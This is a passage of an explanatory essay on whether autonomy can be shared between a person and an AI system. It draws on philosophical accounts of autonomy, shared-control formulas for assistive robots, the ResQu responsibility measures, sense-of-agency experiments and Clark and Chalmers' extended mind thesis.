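# Can autonomy be shared between a person and an AI system?

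## What is autonomy, and what could it mean to share it?

Personal autonomy is self-government, which means deciding and acting by one's own values. The word joins the Greek for "self" and "law", and the Greeks used it of cities that made their own laws. Immanuel Kant gave it a place in ethics, as the capacity to give oneself the moral law instead of taking it from a ruler or a church. Personal autonomy is broader. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* describes it as the ability to make up one's own mind and follow through, whether or not morality is involved, so it also covers choices about jobs or medical treatment.

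People now make many of these choices with AI systems that advise them, draft for them, predict outcomes and sometimes act in their place. Engineers use the term "shared autonomy" when a person and software jointly control a wheelchair or robot arm. Outside engineering, too, it has become natural to speak of a person and an AI system sharing a decision. These ways of speaking leave open whether the person's self-government is also shared, and whether self-government can be shared at all.

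### Two conditions

Most accounts of autonomy include a competence condition, that a person can understand, reason, plan and control herself well enough to decide, and an authenticity condition, that the values behind her decision are her own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes these as two families of conditions because theorists fill in each of them differently. Some competence conditions include freedom from systematic self-deception, and some authenticity conditions require that a person can reflect on her values and endorse them. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) applies both conditions to people who make decisions with AI support, and counts memory, imagination and emotional regulation among the competences.

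The conditions can fail separately. A feverish patient may know what matters to her but be unable to follow an explanation of her treatment. Another patient may reason without error from a value that someone deceived her into holding.

Philosophers distinguish basic autonomy from an ideal that perhaps nobody attains. Basic autonomy is a minimum that most adults meet, and it protects them from others who would decide for them "for their own good". If an AI system moves someone a little further from the ideal, she does not thereby lose her right to decide for herself. A person can also be autonomous in one part of her life but not in another. An addicted smoker, for example, may run her affairs well but be unable to control her smoking. Buijsman and colleagues use this point to explain why some losses of autonomy are harmless. A programmer who can no longer write certain code unaided has lost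 autonomy in that task, but with the AI system she may be better able to do what she set out to do. They regard a loss of control over one's decisions and values as much more serious. The claim that AI "reduces autonomy" is therefore not very informative unless it specifies which decisions are affected and which condition of autonomy has been weakened.

A patient with a chronic bowel disease is deciding whether to have an operation. Drugs partly control the disease but leave her with fatigue and frequent bad weeks. The operation would probably end her symptoms, with some risk of a lasting complication. Medical knowledge does not settle the choice, because it depends on how much she minds each prospect, and she uses an AI assistant to help her decide. Whether the resulting decision is her own depends on what makes any decision a person's own, and the main accounts of autonomy disagree about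 that.

### What the main accounts make of outside help

In the 1970s Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin started from the fact that people have desires about their own desires. The patient may be afraid of surgery and wish that her fear did not govern her. Frankfurt called such a wish, about which desire should move her to act, a second-order volition. If she avoids the operation out of a fear she would rather not act on, she resembles the addict who takes a drug while wishing she could resist it. If she endorses the desire she acts on, the action is her own. Frankfurt's subject was strictly freedom of the will, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, but later writers adopted his account as a model of autonomy. Dworkin (1981), in *The Concept of Autonomy*, likewise held that a person is autonomous only when she identifies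 with the influences that move her.

On Frankfurt's version the source of a desire is irrelevant. The assistant may have suggested the operation, argued for it and even first interested her in a life without drugs. So long as she now stands behind the desire wholeheartedly, it is as much hers as any other. That makes room for a great deal of help, and critics think it makes room for too much: a hypnotist could implant the second-order volition along with the desire, and the patient would pass the test. Dworkin's account has a safeguard here. The process of identifying must itself be free of influences that would make it alien to the person, a requirement that Vice (1999), in *Personal Autonomy*, discusses under Dworkin's name for it, procedural independence. (Dworkin later dropped the demand for actual identification and asked only, on this point, that a person be able to raise the question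 whether she identifies with a desire.)

Frankfurt's account also faces a regress. If endorsement makes a desire hers, something has to make the endorsement hers, and a further endorsement raises the same question again. Frankfurt replied that the regress ends when she commits herself without reservation and sees no reason to deliberate further. But an assistant that was good at settling doubts could produce that state, so the reply does little to answer the hypnotist case.

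John Christman's remedy is to look at how a person acquired her values. Someone brainwashed into a desire is not autonomous with respect to it, even if she is content with it now. Two patients with the same preference and the same reasons may therefore differ in autonomy, because one weighed what the assistant told her and the other drifted into her view over months of messages whose slant she never noticed. One objection to this account is that a person may resent the way her parents forced music on her and still embrace the love of music that resulted. Another, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) raises against historical accounts in general, is that it is hard to say which histories spoil a value without relying on the idea of autonomy that the history was supposed to explain. Still, judging help from an AI system seems to require asking how a person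 acquired her values, because nobody could tell the two patients apart by examining their present states of mind.

Michael Bratman locates a person's own standpoint in the plans and policies that organize her life over time. Some of these policies are about how to deliberate. The patient, for example, may have resolved after a wasted year to give little weight to small risks and a great deal to being able to work. A choice that fits such a policy is hers in a way that a choice made in a passing mood is not. On this view, outside help supports self-government when it reminds her of her policies as she chooses, which an assistant with a record of earlier conversations could do rather well. But people also govern themselves by abandoning a plan, or even the values behind it, so an assistant that held her to a resolution from two years ago might be keeping her from changing her mind.

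The conditions discussed so far concern the person's own attitudes and where they came from. Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), adds a condition about her circumstances. Besides suitable mental abilities and independence from coercion and manipulation, she needs an adequate range of options. Raz gives the example of a man who lives at the bottom of a pit and can decide when to eat and sleep but nothing important. Suppose that the assistant leaves the operation off its list of treatments. The patient may endorse her choice of drugs, based on values she acquired in an unobjectionable way and in line with all her plans, and still have had too little to decide. An assistant that found a third treatment, one her doctors had overlooked, might instead expand her options. Philosophers dispute what makes a range adequate. Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, argues that the conditions are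 considerably more demanding than people commonly suppose and that, contrary to Raz, some people may need access even to bad options.

Raz's requirement of independence already concerns how others treat a person, and *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* finds his account more deeply relational than readers may have appreciated. Relational autonomy as a distinct position comes from feminist philosophy, particularly work that Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar published in 2000. Feminist critics had objected that philosophers usually portrayed autonomy as the virtue of a self-made man who needed nobody. Mackenzie and Stoljar still valued autonomy, but argued that self-government depends on, or partly consists in, relations with others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* distinguishes these two claims. On the causal reading, parents, teachers and friends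 help a person develop the capacities she needs for autonomy, and bad relations stunt them. On the constitutive reading, the relations are part of what autonomy is. Marina Oshana, for instance, denies that a slave can be autonomous, whatever the slave thinks or endorses, because a slave lacks actual power over the choices that shape a life.

Thomas Hill's Deferential Wife is a much-discussed test case. She moves to a new city for her husband's career, invites the guests he likes and counts her own interests as less important than his, all without ambivalence. A patient might defer to the assistant in the same way, gladly letting it settle what she wants as well as how to get it. By Frankfurt's test, both govern themselves. Many feminist philosophers would not say this of the wife, but their reasons differ. Some hold that nobody can autonomously prefer subservience. Others ask whether she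 respects and trusts herself enough to have her own point of view. Andrea Westlund puts much weight on whether the wife is prepared to answer to other people for the way she lives.

An AI assistant could give the patient sound advice in a way that convinced her she was incompetent. On this view, it would have weakened her self-government even though it improved her choice. Self-trust can't be all there is to autonomy, since people sometimes have it without deserving it; the stock example is the brash teenager. Still, a relational account includes something the other accounts can miss, which is how dealing with an assistant over a long time affects a person between decisions.

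None of these philosophers treats receiving help as a loss of autonomy in itself. We therefore cannot tell whose decision it was just from the fact that an AI system contributed to it.

### Machine autonomy, agency and responsibility

Writers on AI often use "autonomy" in another sense, machine autonomy, which is a system's ability to operate without human supervision. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, treat it as one item in a profile of capacities that make something an agent: representing its surroundings, having goals, attaching expected values to possible behaviour, choosing, planning, learning, and doing all of this more or less without outside control. A system can score highly on every item while pursuing goals someone else has set, as most AI agents now do.

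Agency, the capacity to act towards goals, requires even less. Chai and Railton are willing to grant a little of it to a sponge larva, which swims towards light and finds a place on the reef to settle, and to a robotic vacuum cleaner. Hardly anyone would say that either has values of its own.

An argument that switches between the two senses of autonomy can look convincing. It might begin with the claim that the assistant becomes more autonomous as its makers improve it. It then adds that more machine autonomy means less human control, as Chai and Railton observe of driverless vehicles. It concludes that autonomy passes from the patient to the assistant, and that they share it at the point where each holds a part.

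Machine autonomy means operating without supervision, while personal autonomy means self-government, so a gain in one need not come from a loss in the other. Suppose an implanted pump adjusts a patient's dose overnight without consulting anyone. The pump has a fair amount of machine autonomy, and the patient has less control over the dose. But she may have more say over her life, because she sleeps through the night and can go to work. Now suppose a hospital clerk must approve every message an AI assistant writes before the patient sees it. The assistant has almost no machine autonomy, but if the clerk approves messages that exaggerate the dangers of surgery, the patient's self-government still suffers.

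Responsibility should also be separated from autonomy. Othello acts on a false belief when he kills Desdemona, but the act is still his own, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on personal autonomy. If the belief had been reasonable, he might have been less to blame, but the act would still have been his. Similarly, the patient may choose surgery based on figures that she had every reason to trust but that turn out to be wrong. The decision is arguably still hers, though nobody would blame her for it. Conversely, someone who hands a choice to a system she knows to be faulty may be to blame for an outcome she never chose. We therefore can't determine who governed a decision just by knowing who is responsible, or by knowing that there is a responsibility gap (a harm for which someone seems to deserve blame although no one meets the conditions for it).

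### Five ways to share a decision

The patient and the assistant could share her decision in at least five senses.

- They divide control of the outcome. The patient scores both treatments, the assistant scores them too, and the hospital's software adds up the scores and books whichever treatment comes out ahead.
- The assistant works as part of her own thinking. She has relied on it for years. It holds her medical history and her notes on what the bad weeks were like, and she consults it as readily as she consults her memory. Some philosophers believe that a mind can extend beyond the skull, and they might count the assistant as part of hers.
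- The assistant supports her thinking. It explains each treatment in words that she can follow, asks what she hopes for and what she dreads, points out where her answers conflict, and leaves the choice to her.
- They decide jointly. Each puts forward reasons, either may object, and they go on until they agree on what "we" should do, roughly as a couple settles on a house.
- She delegates the choice. She tells the assistant what matters to her, authorises it to pick a treatment and make the appointment, and learns the result afterwards.

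These arrangements require very different things of the assistant. To divide control, the hospital needs only a rule for combining two inputs, and a device much simpler than the assistant could supply one of them. A joint decision seems to need a partner that can accept a reason and keep an agreement. If the assistant is part of the patient's mind, she is not, strictly speaking, sharing her decision, because there is no second party.

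In each case, however, the outcome depends on something that looks, at first sight, like something other than the patient. That makes trouble for three claims that are all tempting:

1. A decision is autonomous only so far as it is up to the person who makes it.
2. So far as a decision is up to something else, it is not up to her.
3. Every decision is partly up to something else: an upbringing, a language, a doctor's explanation.

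Together they imply that nobody ever makes a fully autonomous decision, and that each new source of help makes a person a little less autonomous. Few who write about autonomy would accept this. Annette Baier called human beings "second persons" because they are formed and cared for by others, and on the relational view a person without such a history would be less able to govern herself. The entry on personal autonomy acknowledges that everyone is subject to influences they did not authorise. It is hard to distinguish the influences that undermine self-government from those that merely play a part in it, and the entry calls the distinction "extremely elusive".

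One might reply that the third claim confuses what a decision depends on with what settles it. The patient's decision depends on her doctor's explanation, much as it depends on her having slept, but the explanation does not settle it. The same encyclopedia entry contains material for a stronger reply. Only the person herself can initiate her actions, so her authority over them cannot pass to anyone else, and even when she follows advice she acts on her own judgement that she should follow it. If self-government were only this authority, sharing it would be impossible and unnecessary, because any help would simply be material for a decision that remained hers. But this authority is only the form of self-government. A patient who signs whatever the assistant recommends, and could not bring herself to do otherwise, keeps her authority only in the way a figurehead does who signs every law but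 has no say in any of them.

The second claim seems to fit some of the five arrangements better than others. It seems right when software adds up two scores, since the assistant's score may lead to a treatment that the patient ranked lower, but wrong when the assistant clears up a risk that she had misunderstood, because she then has more say in what happens to her than she would have had alone. Delegation is harder to classify, because the patient has not chosen between the treatments, but the assistant chose on her authority and by her account of what matters.

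## How is control divided between a person and a machine, and can the shares be measured?

Dividing control of an outcome is the simplest of the five ways to share a decision, and engineers can write it as a formula. They call it shared control, or "shared autonomy", and use it because a robot can have more ways to move than a person can easily control. A robot hand grasping a glass can move and turn in six ways, while a joystick has only two or three, and some users can barely move the joystick.

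*Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways of dividing control. Control can pass between the person and the machine at set points in a task. Each can also handle a separate part of the movement, so that the user positions the hand while the machine turns it and sets the grip strength. In the most fluid arrangement, both control the same movement at once, and the machine blends their commands into one.

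### Blending two commands

Suppose that a woman with a tremor is steering a robot arm towards a table, with a mug on the left and a glass on the right. The software starts by inferring her goal from her inputs. One common method assigns a probability to each possible goal and updates it with every push of the joystick. Say that the mug and the glass start out equally likely, and that she pushes towards the object she wants four times out of five. One push to the right raises the probability of the glass to 80%, and another raises it to 94%. If she then pushes left, the probability drops back to 80%, so the software still treats the glass as her goal. (Other systems use neural networks trained on muscle signals or eye movements. According to Farhadi and colleagues, these can be very accurate, but they cope badly with goals that were missing from their training data.)

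Next, the software computes what it would do to reach the glass, which in a simple system is to head for it in a straight line. It then combines its own command with hers:

u = (1 − a)·u_human + a·u_machine

The commands are usually velocities, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the machine's share. At a = 0 the woman steers alone, and at a = 1 the machine does. Some designers fix a in advance, while others let it rise with the software's confidence that it has identified the goal.

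Suppose a is 0.7, she pushes left at 10 cm/s, and the machine steers right at 10 cm/s. If movement to the right is positive, the arm's velocity is 0.3 × (−10) + 0.7 × 10 = 4 cm/s, so it moves right, opposite to her push.

Whether this overrode her will or served it depends on why she pushed left. If the tremor jerked her hand, the machine did what she wanted. If she had changed her mind and wanted the mug, the machine overrode her, and she would have had to push left at more than 23 cm/s to move the arm left at all. If she still wanted the glass but was steering around a vase that the cameras had missed, the machine had the right goal but the wrong route. The formula's numbers are the same in all three cases because it blends commands, which are only evidence of what a person wants.

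The coefficient is also a poor guide to who is in charge. If she and the machine both command the arm to move right at 10 cm/s, it moves at that velocity whatever the value of a. The machine's share matters only when the two commands differ, so to tell who is in charge, we need to know what the system does when they conflict.

*SAPS* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared three rules for such conflicts, using a robot arm run by a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Under "takeover", *a* falls to 0 whenever the user gives a command. Under "blending", it falls to 0.5. The third rule sets *a* by the angle between the two commands, so a user who pushes directly against the machine gets almost complete control. With this rule, *a* in the example would fall to about 0.002 and the arm would move left at nearly 10 cm/s.

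Fourteen people without disabilities tried these rules in simulation, and thirteen of them also used a real arm to stack cups and take a pen out of a cup. On the real arm, the model alone succeeded in 8.3% of attempts and users alone in 34.5%. With takeover, success rose to 77.4%, although users steered less than half of the time. Blending also raised success on the real arm, to 64.3%, but in simulation blending and users working alone both succeeded 44% of the time, compared with 75% for the rule based on the angle. Blending also didn't make the simulated tasks less taxing. Zhou and colleagues think this is probably because one task required users to push against the machine for a long stretch. With a at 0.5, two equal and opposite commands cancel, so the arm stands still.

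### How much control people want to keep

Assistance that improves people's performance can also lower their sense of agency, the feeling of being the one who causes an action and its effects. Designers have often assumed that users will want any assistance that helps them perform better. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (Collier, Narayan and Admoni, 2025) reports a study in which 24 people guided a robot arm to objects with a joystick. In one part, the researchers varied the level of assistance without revealing it, and in another, participants set it themselves with a dial. The arm moved only while the participant pushed the joystick, and for most of its path the participant also controlled its speed, so the assistance affected only its direction. Even so, more assistance lowered people's sense of agency while improving their performance, measured by the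 length of the arm's path.

Collier and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which people with spinal cord injuries used a robot arm over three weeks, either steering it themselves or letting it run by itself. Letting it run took much less effort, but average satisfaction at the end was higher for steering. In another study, users who could customise how their control was blended with the machine's chose settings that performed worse than the best one, even after trying it.

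These findings seem to conflict with Zhou and colleagues' study, in which none of the thirteen people who used the real arm ranked unassisted steering first. But six of them ranked takeover first, more than chose any other method. People may want what takeover offers, which is less work without being overruled. *Locomotion Variability and User Experience in Smart Wheelchair Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) gives some support to this reading. Continuous assistance lowered people's sense of agency compared with driving unaided. People felt more agency, and performed the task no worse, when the wheelchair assisted only where the task called for it and otherwise allowed their natural variations in steering.

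People may care even more about who designed a machine's behaviour than about who is steering it. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, described four household robots to 21 people and asked them to rate, on a five-point scale, how much agency they would feel with each. A statistical model fitted to the answers gave 3.4 for a robot the user operates remotely, 2.5 for one the user programs by demonstration, 1.5 for a fully autonomous one and 1.4 for one a professional operates remotely. The programmed robot works without the user, so the blending formula would give the user no share of control while it works, yet participants rated it well above the robot operated by a professional.

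The participants' preferences depended on how risky the task was. For watering plants or fetching the mail, most preferred one of the two robots that act by themselves. For preparing a snack for a child with allergies, they overwhelmingly wanted to operate the robot themselves. The 21 participants, 18 of them women, were young adults at one American university, and they were giving opinions about imagined robots. Still, the survey suggests that a person can regard an action as her own because she specified in advance how it should be done, and the formula has no term for such advance instructions.

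### Proposing, advising and authorising

The formula also has no term for a suggestion. If an assistant says "take the left-hand bridge" and the traveller thinks it over and agrees, the exchange consists of a proposal, an evaluation and then an action, not two commands that can be averaged. A standard planning model can hide these steps by treating her consent as another event with some probability. In *From Proposal to Execution*, Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib (2026) propose representing them explicitly.

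In their model, the machine has four possible moves: carry out an action, advise one, request authorisation for one, or do nothing. The person can carry out an action, evaluate a proposal, ask for advice, or stay passive. An explicit rule determines the outcome of each pair of moves, given how much authority each party has and how much attention the person is paying. If the person accepts advice, she carries out the action herself, but if she authorises a request, the machine carries it out. If she rejects either, she chooses for herself. If she is not paying attention, she may neither accept nor reject a proposal, and the system then falls back on a recovery routine.

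Their example is a choice between three bridges, each with an immediate payoff and a probable later one. The person discounts the later payoff to 20% of its value, while the robot discounts it only to 99%.

- The first bridge pays 15 at once and later 10 with probability 0.8. By her reckoning it is worth 15 + 0.2 × 0.8 × 10 = 16.6, and she takes it if left to herself.
- The second costs her 15 to cross, and would cost the robot 40. It later pays 150 with probability 0.99.
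- The third pays the robot 20 at once and later 112 with probability 0.9. It is worth about 120 by the robot's reckoning, and the robot takes it if left to itself.

Suppose the robot advises her to take the second bridge. If she accepts, she crosses at her lower cost, and Shekhar and colleagues value the result at −15 + 0.99 × 0.99 × 150, or about 132, which is better than either party would have done alone. If she refuses, she takes the first bridge and the result is 16.6. Advising therefore beats letting the robot act alone only if she accepts at least 90% of the time. The example assumes that an attentive person accepts 95% of the time, which gives an average of 126, and that an inattentive person accepts 20% of the time, which gives about 40.

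However, the value of 132 depends on the robot's discount rate. At her own rate, the second bridge is worth −15 + 0.2 × 0.99 × 150 = 14.7, slightly less than the bridge she would have chosen. She might accept the advice because it made her see that she had been neglecting her future, in which case it helped her to govern herself, or because the robot sounded sure. The model counts her acceptance as the same success in either case, although, unlike the blending formula, it does record that she had the chance to refuse.

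### Measuring the human share

When a person has the final say but nearly always follows a system's advice, it is natural to wonder how much she contributes. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, offer a way to calculate it. The "responsibility" in the name is causal: how much the person contributes to what happens, as distinct from whether she deserves blame. Their measure uses entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. For a variable X whose possible values x have probabilities p(x), entropy is

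H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The result of a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a result that is certain has an entropy of 0. Douer and Meyer define the human share in an outcome Z as

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁ … Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

Z is the action finally taken. Y₁ to Yₘ are the machine's measurements, Yₐ is its analysis of them and Yₛ is the action it selects. The numerator is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains for someone who knows everything the machine contributed. The model assumes no other source of noise, so whatever remains must come from the person. Dividing by the total uncertainty gives the person's share, between 0 and 1. The calculation also assumes that the pattern of behaviour is stable over time, which is doubtful while people are still learning to use a system.

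If a system gives yes/no advice Y and the person makes the final choice X, the definition reduces to H(X | Y) / H(X). Suppose the advice is "yes" half the time. A user who always follows it scores 0, because the advice leaves no uncertainty about her choice. Another user departs from it 10% of the time, equally often when it is "yes" and when it is "no". Her choices are still evenly split, so H(X) is 1 bit. The uncertainty that remains given the advice is −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9, or about 0.47 bits, so she scores about 0.47. Departing from one recommendation in ten gives almost half the full score because entropy rises steeply as behaviour stops being predictable. Departing 1% of the time gives about 0.08, and departing half the time gives the full score of 1, because her choices then have no connection with the advice.

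The score doesn't depend on why a user departs from the advice. A user who studies every case and rejects the advice whenever she finds a mistake, which happens 10% of the time, would score 0.47. So would a user who rolls a ten-sided die and does the opposite of the advice whenever it shows a one. A user who always does the opposite would score 0, because the advice predicts her choice perfectly. A conscientious user who checks every recommendation and would reject a bad one, but never finds one, would also score 0, the same as someone who clicks "accept" without reading.

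Douer and Meyer's score tracks causal contribution, as they intended. They also suggest using it to estimate how meaningful a person's involvement is, on the premise that meaningful human control requires some causal responsibility for outcomes. But the user with the die shows that a high score is not enough for control. The conscientious user casts doubt on the premise itself, because she has real control and exercises it by agreeing with the machine.

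An older measure gives each party a responsibility of 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes to the situation that would make that party's action decisive. A user with the final say is already decisive, so N is 0 and her responsibility is 1, even if she has never departed from the advice. Douer and Meyer reject this measure for their purpose because it describes one known event, whereas a system designer needs an average over many uncertain ones. A later extension of their model, *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023), adds measures for single past events. The two measures disagree because the older one concerns what the user could have changed, while Douer and Meyer's concerns what she predictably adds. Self-government seems to involve the power to change the outcome, but it also takes more than that, since a figurehead who signs every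 law has that power and still does not govern.

Douer and Meyer also calculated how a perfectly rational operator would behave with an automated weapon that identifies targets but leaves the final decision to her. If the machine is more than twice as good as she is at telling targets from other objects, her share falls below 20%, and if it is more than three times as good, her share is close to 0. They argue that simply requiring a human "in the loop" therefore does not guarantee that person real influence.

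Her share also depends on whose priorities the machine follows. With a machine three times as good as she is, her share stays below 10% if their thresholds for attacking are similar. It rises to between 40% and 50% if the thresholds differ by a factor of more than ten because the designers weighed false alarms and missed targets differently from her. Her share is higher in that case because she has to correct a machine tuned to other people's values. The share therefore doesn't measure self-government, since giving her a machine that disagreed with her values would raise it without making her more self-governing.

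### What people contribute and what they think they contribute

Real users are not perfectly rational, so *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) compared the share that the model predicts with the share that people actually take and the share they believe they have. Sixty students played factory inspectors who had to reject defective items. Each item appeared as a rectangle, and defective ones tended to be longer, though the lengths overlapped. A red or green light showed how a classification system had classified the item. Students lost points for mistakes, twice as many for accepting a defective item as for rejecting a good one.

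The researchers controlled how accurate the students and the systems were. Half the students judged lengths that overlapped heavily, which made their judgments inaccurate, and the rest judged lengths that overlapped less. Every student worked with two systems for 100 trials each, one that classified 69% of items correctly and one that classified 87%. The felt share in the table is the average answer to three questions, on a scale from 1 to 7.

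| Student | System | Predicted share | Measured share | Felt share (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | Less accurate | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Less accurate | Accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Accurate | Less accurate | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Accurate | Accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The prediction failed badly in only one case. Less accurate students who had an accurate system should have left nearly everything to it, keeping a share of 12%, but their measured share was 46%. They overestimated their own eyesight and would have scored more points by ignoring the rectangles and copying the light. Since they were trying to score points, their larger share of control meant worse decisions by their own standards.

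In a second experiment, 30 students all worked with the heavily overlapping rectangles and used two equally sensitive systems. One was set to the same priorities as the students. The other was biased so strongly towards catching defects that it showed red four times out of five, and only about half of its red lights were correct. The model predicted that students would have a share of 12% with the first system and 73% with the second. Their measured shares were 43% and 85%, and their ratings of their own contribution rose from 2.3 to 4.2. Across the six conditions of the two experiments, the average rating closely tracked the average measured share (a correlation of 0.94). But people seem to have arrived at their ratings indirectly, because how good they thought the system was explained more of the effect than how much they had actually contributed.

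The students were judging the length of rectangles, a task in which everyone agrees on what counts as success. We can therefore learn little from the experiments about sharing a decision that depends on a person's values, such as how much she minds a lasting complication of surgery, because the system has no accuracy to compare with hers.

Bystanders may judge responsibility differently from the people involved. *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) examines an Israeli dairy where an alert signals to the control-room operator that a milk container is empty and needs cleaning. The alert is right 99.975% of the time. Even when the operator believes that a container still holds milk, there is a 99.8% chance that it is empty, so climbing up to check would cost more on average than trusting the alert. The best policy is always to comply,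 which makes the operator's calculated share zero. The researchers then described an incident in which an operator obeyed a false alert and flushed detergent into about 2,000 litres of milk. An operator rated his responsibility as low. The shift supervisor, the quality manager and the finance chief each held him fully responsible, partly because he could have consulted the supervisor first. These are the views of only one person in each role, and a causal measure cannot settle whether any of them was right about blame.

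### Feeling in control

Sense of agency has two levels. The feeling of agency is a background experience of doing something, which people notice mostly when it breaks down, as when they press a switch and nothing happens. The judgement of agency is what someone concludes afterwards if asked whether she caused the outcome. The comparator model, an influential theory, holds that people compare the result they expected with the result they got, and that a noticeable mismatch weakens their sense of agency. This would help explain why continuous assistance bothered the wheelchair users. It also implies that a machine that always guessed correctly what the user wanted could leave the feeling intact, even if she couldn't have made it do anything else. *Control Without Control* (2026) proposes designing assistive robots on this basis. They would respond to a user's natural behaviour, so that she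 might feel in control without giving any explicit command.

Researchers measure the judgement of agency with questionnaires, and the feeling of agency mostly with intentional binding, an effect that Patrick Haggard and colleagues reported in 2002. They found that people perceive a voluntary act and its outcome as closer together in time than they really were, and an involuntary movement and its outcome as further apart. An experimenter can therefore ask people to estimate a delay of a few hundred milliseconds between an act and its outcome, and take underestimates as a sign that they felt responsible for the outcome.

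Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, used this method to study people who tell a computer what to do. In their first experiment, 36 people took part online. In each trial, the participant pressed a key, a beep sounded, a synthetic voice said "up", "down", "left" or "right", and a square moved in that direction. In half of the 120 trials participants chose the direction with an arrow key, and in the other half they pressed the space bar and the computer chose at random. Participants underestimated the time between the key press and the beep, as people usually do with their own actions. They got the time between the beep and the voice about right, and overestimated the time between the voice and the movement. Choosing the direction made no difference to these estimates.

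The second experiment was a small game, because a moving square gives people little reason to care about the result. Fifty people steered a ghost left or right, gaining or losing points, again through a voice that announced the direction. The researchers removed the beep. After every 18 trials, participants rated how much they had caused the ghost's movement, from 0 ("I did not cause the movement") to 4 ("It was me who caused the movement"). After correcting for the length of the interval, Didion and colleagues found that participants underestimated the time between key press and voice by 42 milliseconds on average. Participants overestimated the time between voice and movement by 31 milliseconds, which was not clearly different from zero.

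There was again no binding for the final outcome, whether or not participants had chosen the direction. Their judgements, however, depended heavily on whether they had. People who had picked the direction mostly said they had caused the movement, and people who had pressed the space bar mostly said they had not, even when the ghost had won them points. Didion and colleagues conclude that designers who want users to take responsibility should not rely on instinct, and recommend building in moments that make people stop and reflect on what they are telling a computer to do.

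The missing feeling should be interpreted with care. Participants estimated the time between the voice and the movement, neither of which was their own act. The experiment did not test whether they would have perceived their key press and the ghost's movement as closer together in time. The effect also does not seem specific to computers. In the study of human pairs that Didion and colleagues took as their model, one person's key press prompted another person to press a key, and neither showed binding for the final result. A manager who tells a colleague to send a letter has decided that it should be sent, even if she feels that she has done little.

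People can also feel more control than they have. Gamblers bet more when they start the bet themselves, although the odds are the same. Stage magicians exploit something similar in "forcing", where a spectator believes he freely picked a card that the magician chose beforehand. *Forced Yet Free* (2026), a paper on this technique, cites several critics of intentional binding. Some attribute the effect to causation instead of intention, and others find no evidence that it is related to intention. If they are right, the time estimates don't measure the feeling of agency. A questionnaire might not work much better with the spectator, since he would presumably say, after thinking about it, that he chose the card himself.

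## Can an AI system be part of the person who decides?

The formulas for dividing control treat the person and the machine as two parties and measure how much each contributes. Some philosophers think the two are sometimes a single party. If the assistant that has kept the patient's medical notes for years is part of her mind, she is not sharing her decision with a second party when she uses it.

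### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, discuss the computer game Tetris, in which players must judge whether a falling shape will fit a slot. A player can rotate the shape in her head, which takes about 1,000 milliseconds, or rotate it on the screen with a button, which takes about 300, including the time to select the button. Players often press the button to find out whether the shape fits, not only to position it. If a brain implant rotated the image as fast as the computer does, using it would clearly be a way of thinking. The button does the same job, and the only obvious difference is that it is outside the skull. Clark and Chalmers conclude, in what philosophers call the parity principle, that if we would call a process thinking when it happened in the head, we should also call it thinking when it happens outside.

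Clark and Chalmers extend the argument from processes to beliefs by comparing two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes whatever he learns in a notebook he always carries, so he looks up the address and goes there too. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry does for him what a stored memory does for her.

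Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto's belief about the address explains his walk, just as Inga's explains hers. If Otto believed only that the address is in his notebook, every explanation of his behaviour would need an extra step about the notebook, and nobody explains Inga's walk by her beliefs about her memory. They also imagine a twin who is physically identical to Otto from the skin inwards, but who once wrote "51st Street" in his notebook by mistake and so walks there. On their view, the two men have different beliefs although their brains are the same.

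They list four features that make Otto's case convincing:

- He rarely acts on a matter that the notebook covers without consulting it.
- He can get at the information without difficulty.
- He automatically accepts what he reads there.
- He consciously accepted the information at some point in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

Clark and Chalmers consider the first three crucial. They are less sure that a belief must have been accepted in the past, since people can perhaps acquire beliefs without noticing.

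### Testing an assistant with a memory

In an interview that Stephen Downes quotes on his blog, Clark predicts that people will soon routinely use personalised AI to extend their minds. Whether the patient's assistant already extends her mind depends on which of its functions we test.

The AI system does well on constancy because she has it on her phone and rarely makes a medical decision without it. An occasional outage would not disqualify it, because Inga also loses access to her memories when she is asleep or drunk. But Clark worries, according to a New Scientist feature, that people who extend themselves into online services become vulnerable to power cuts and cyberattacks.

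Ease of access is harder to judge, because finding something in an assistant's memory takes more steps than opening a notebook. In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) explain one common method, retrieval-augmented generation, by building a chatbot that answers questions about Clark's philosophy. They split 58 of his publications into chunks and used a program to turn each chunk into a list of 1,536 numbers, so that chunks with similar meanings got similar lists. When a user asks a question, the software converts it the same way, finds the closest chunks and passes them to a language model along with the question.

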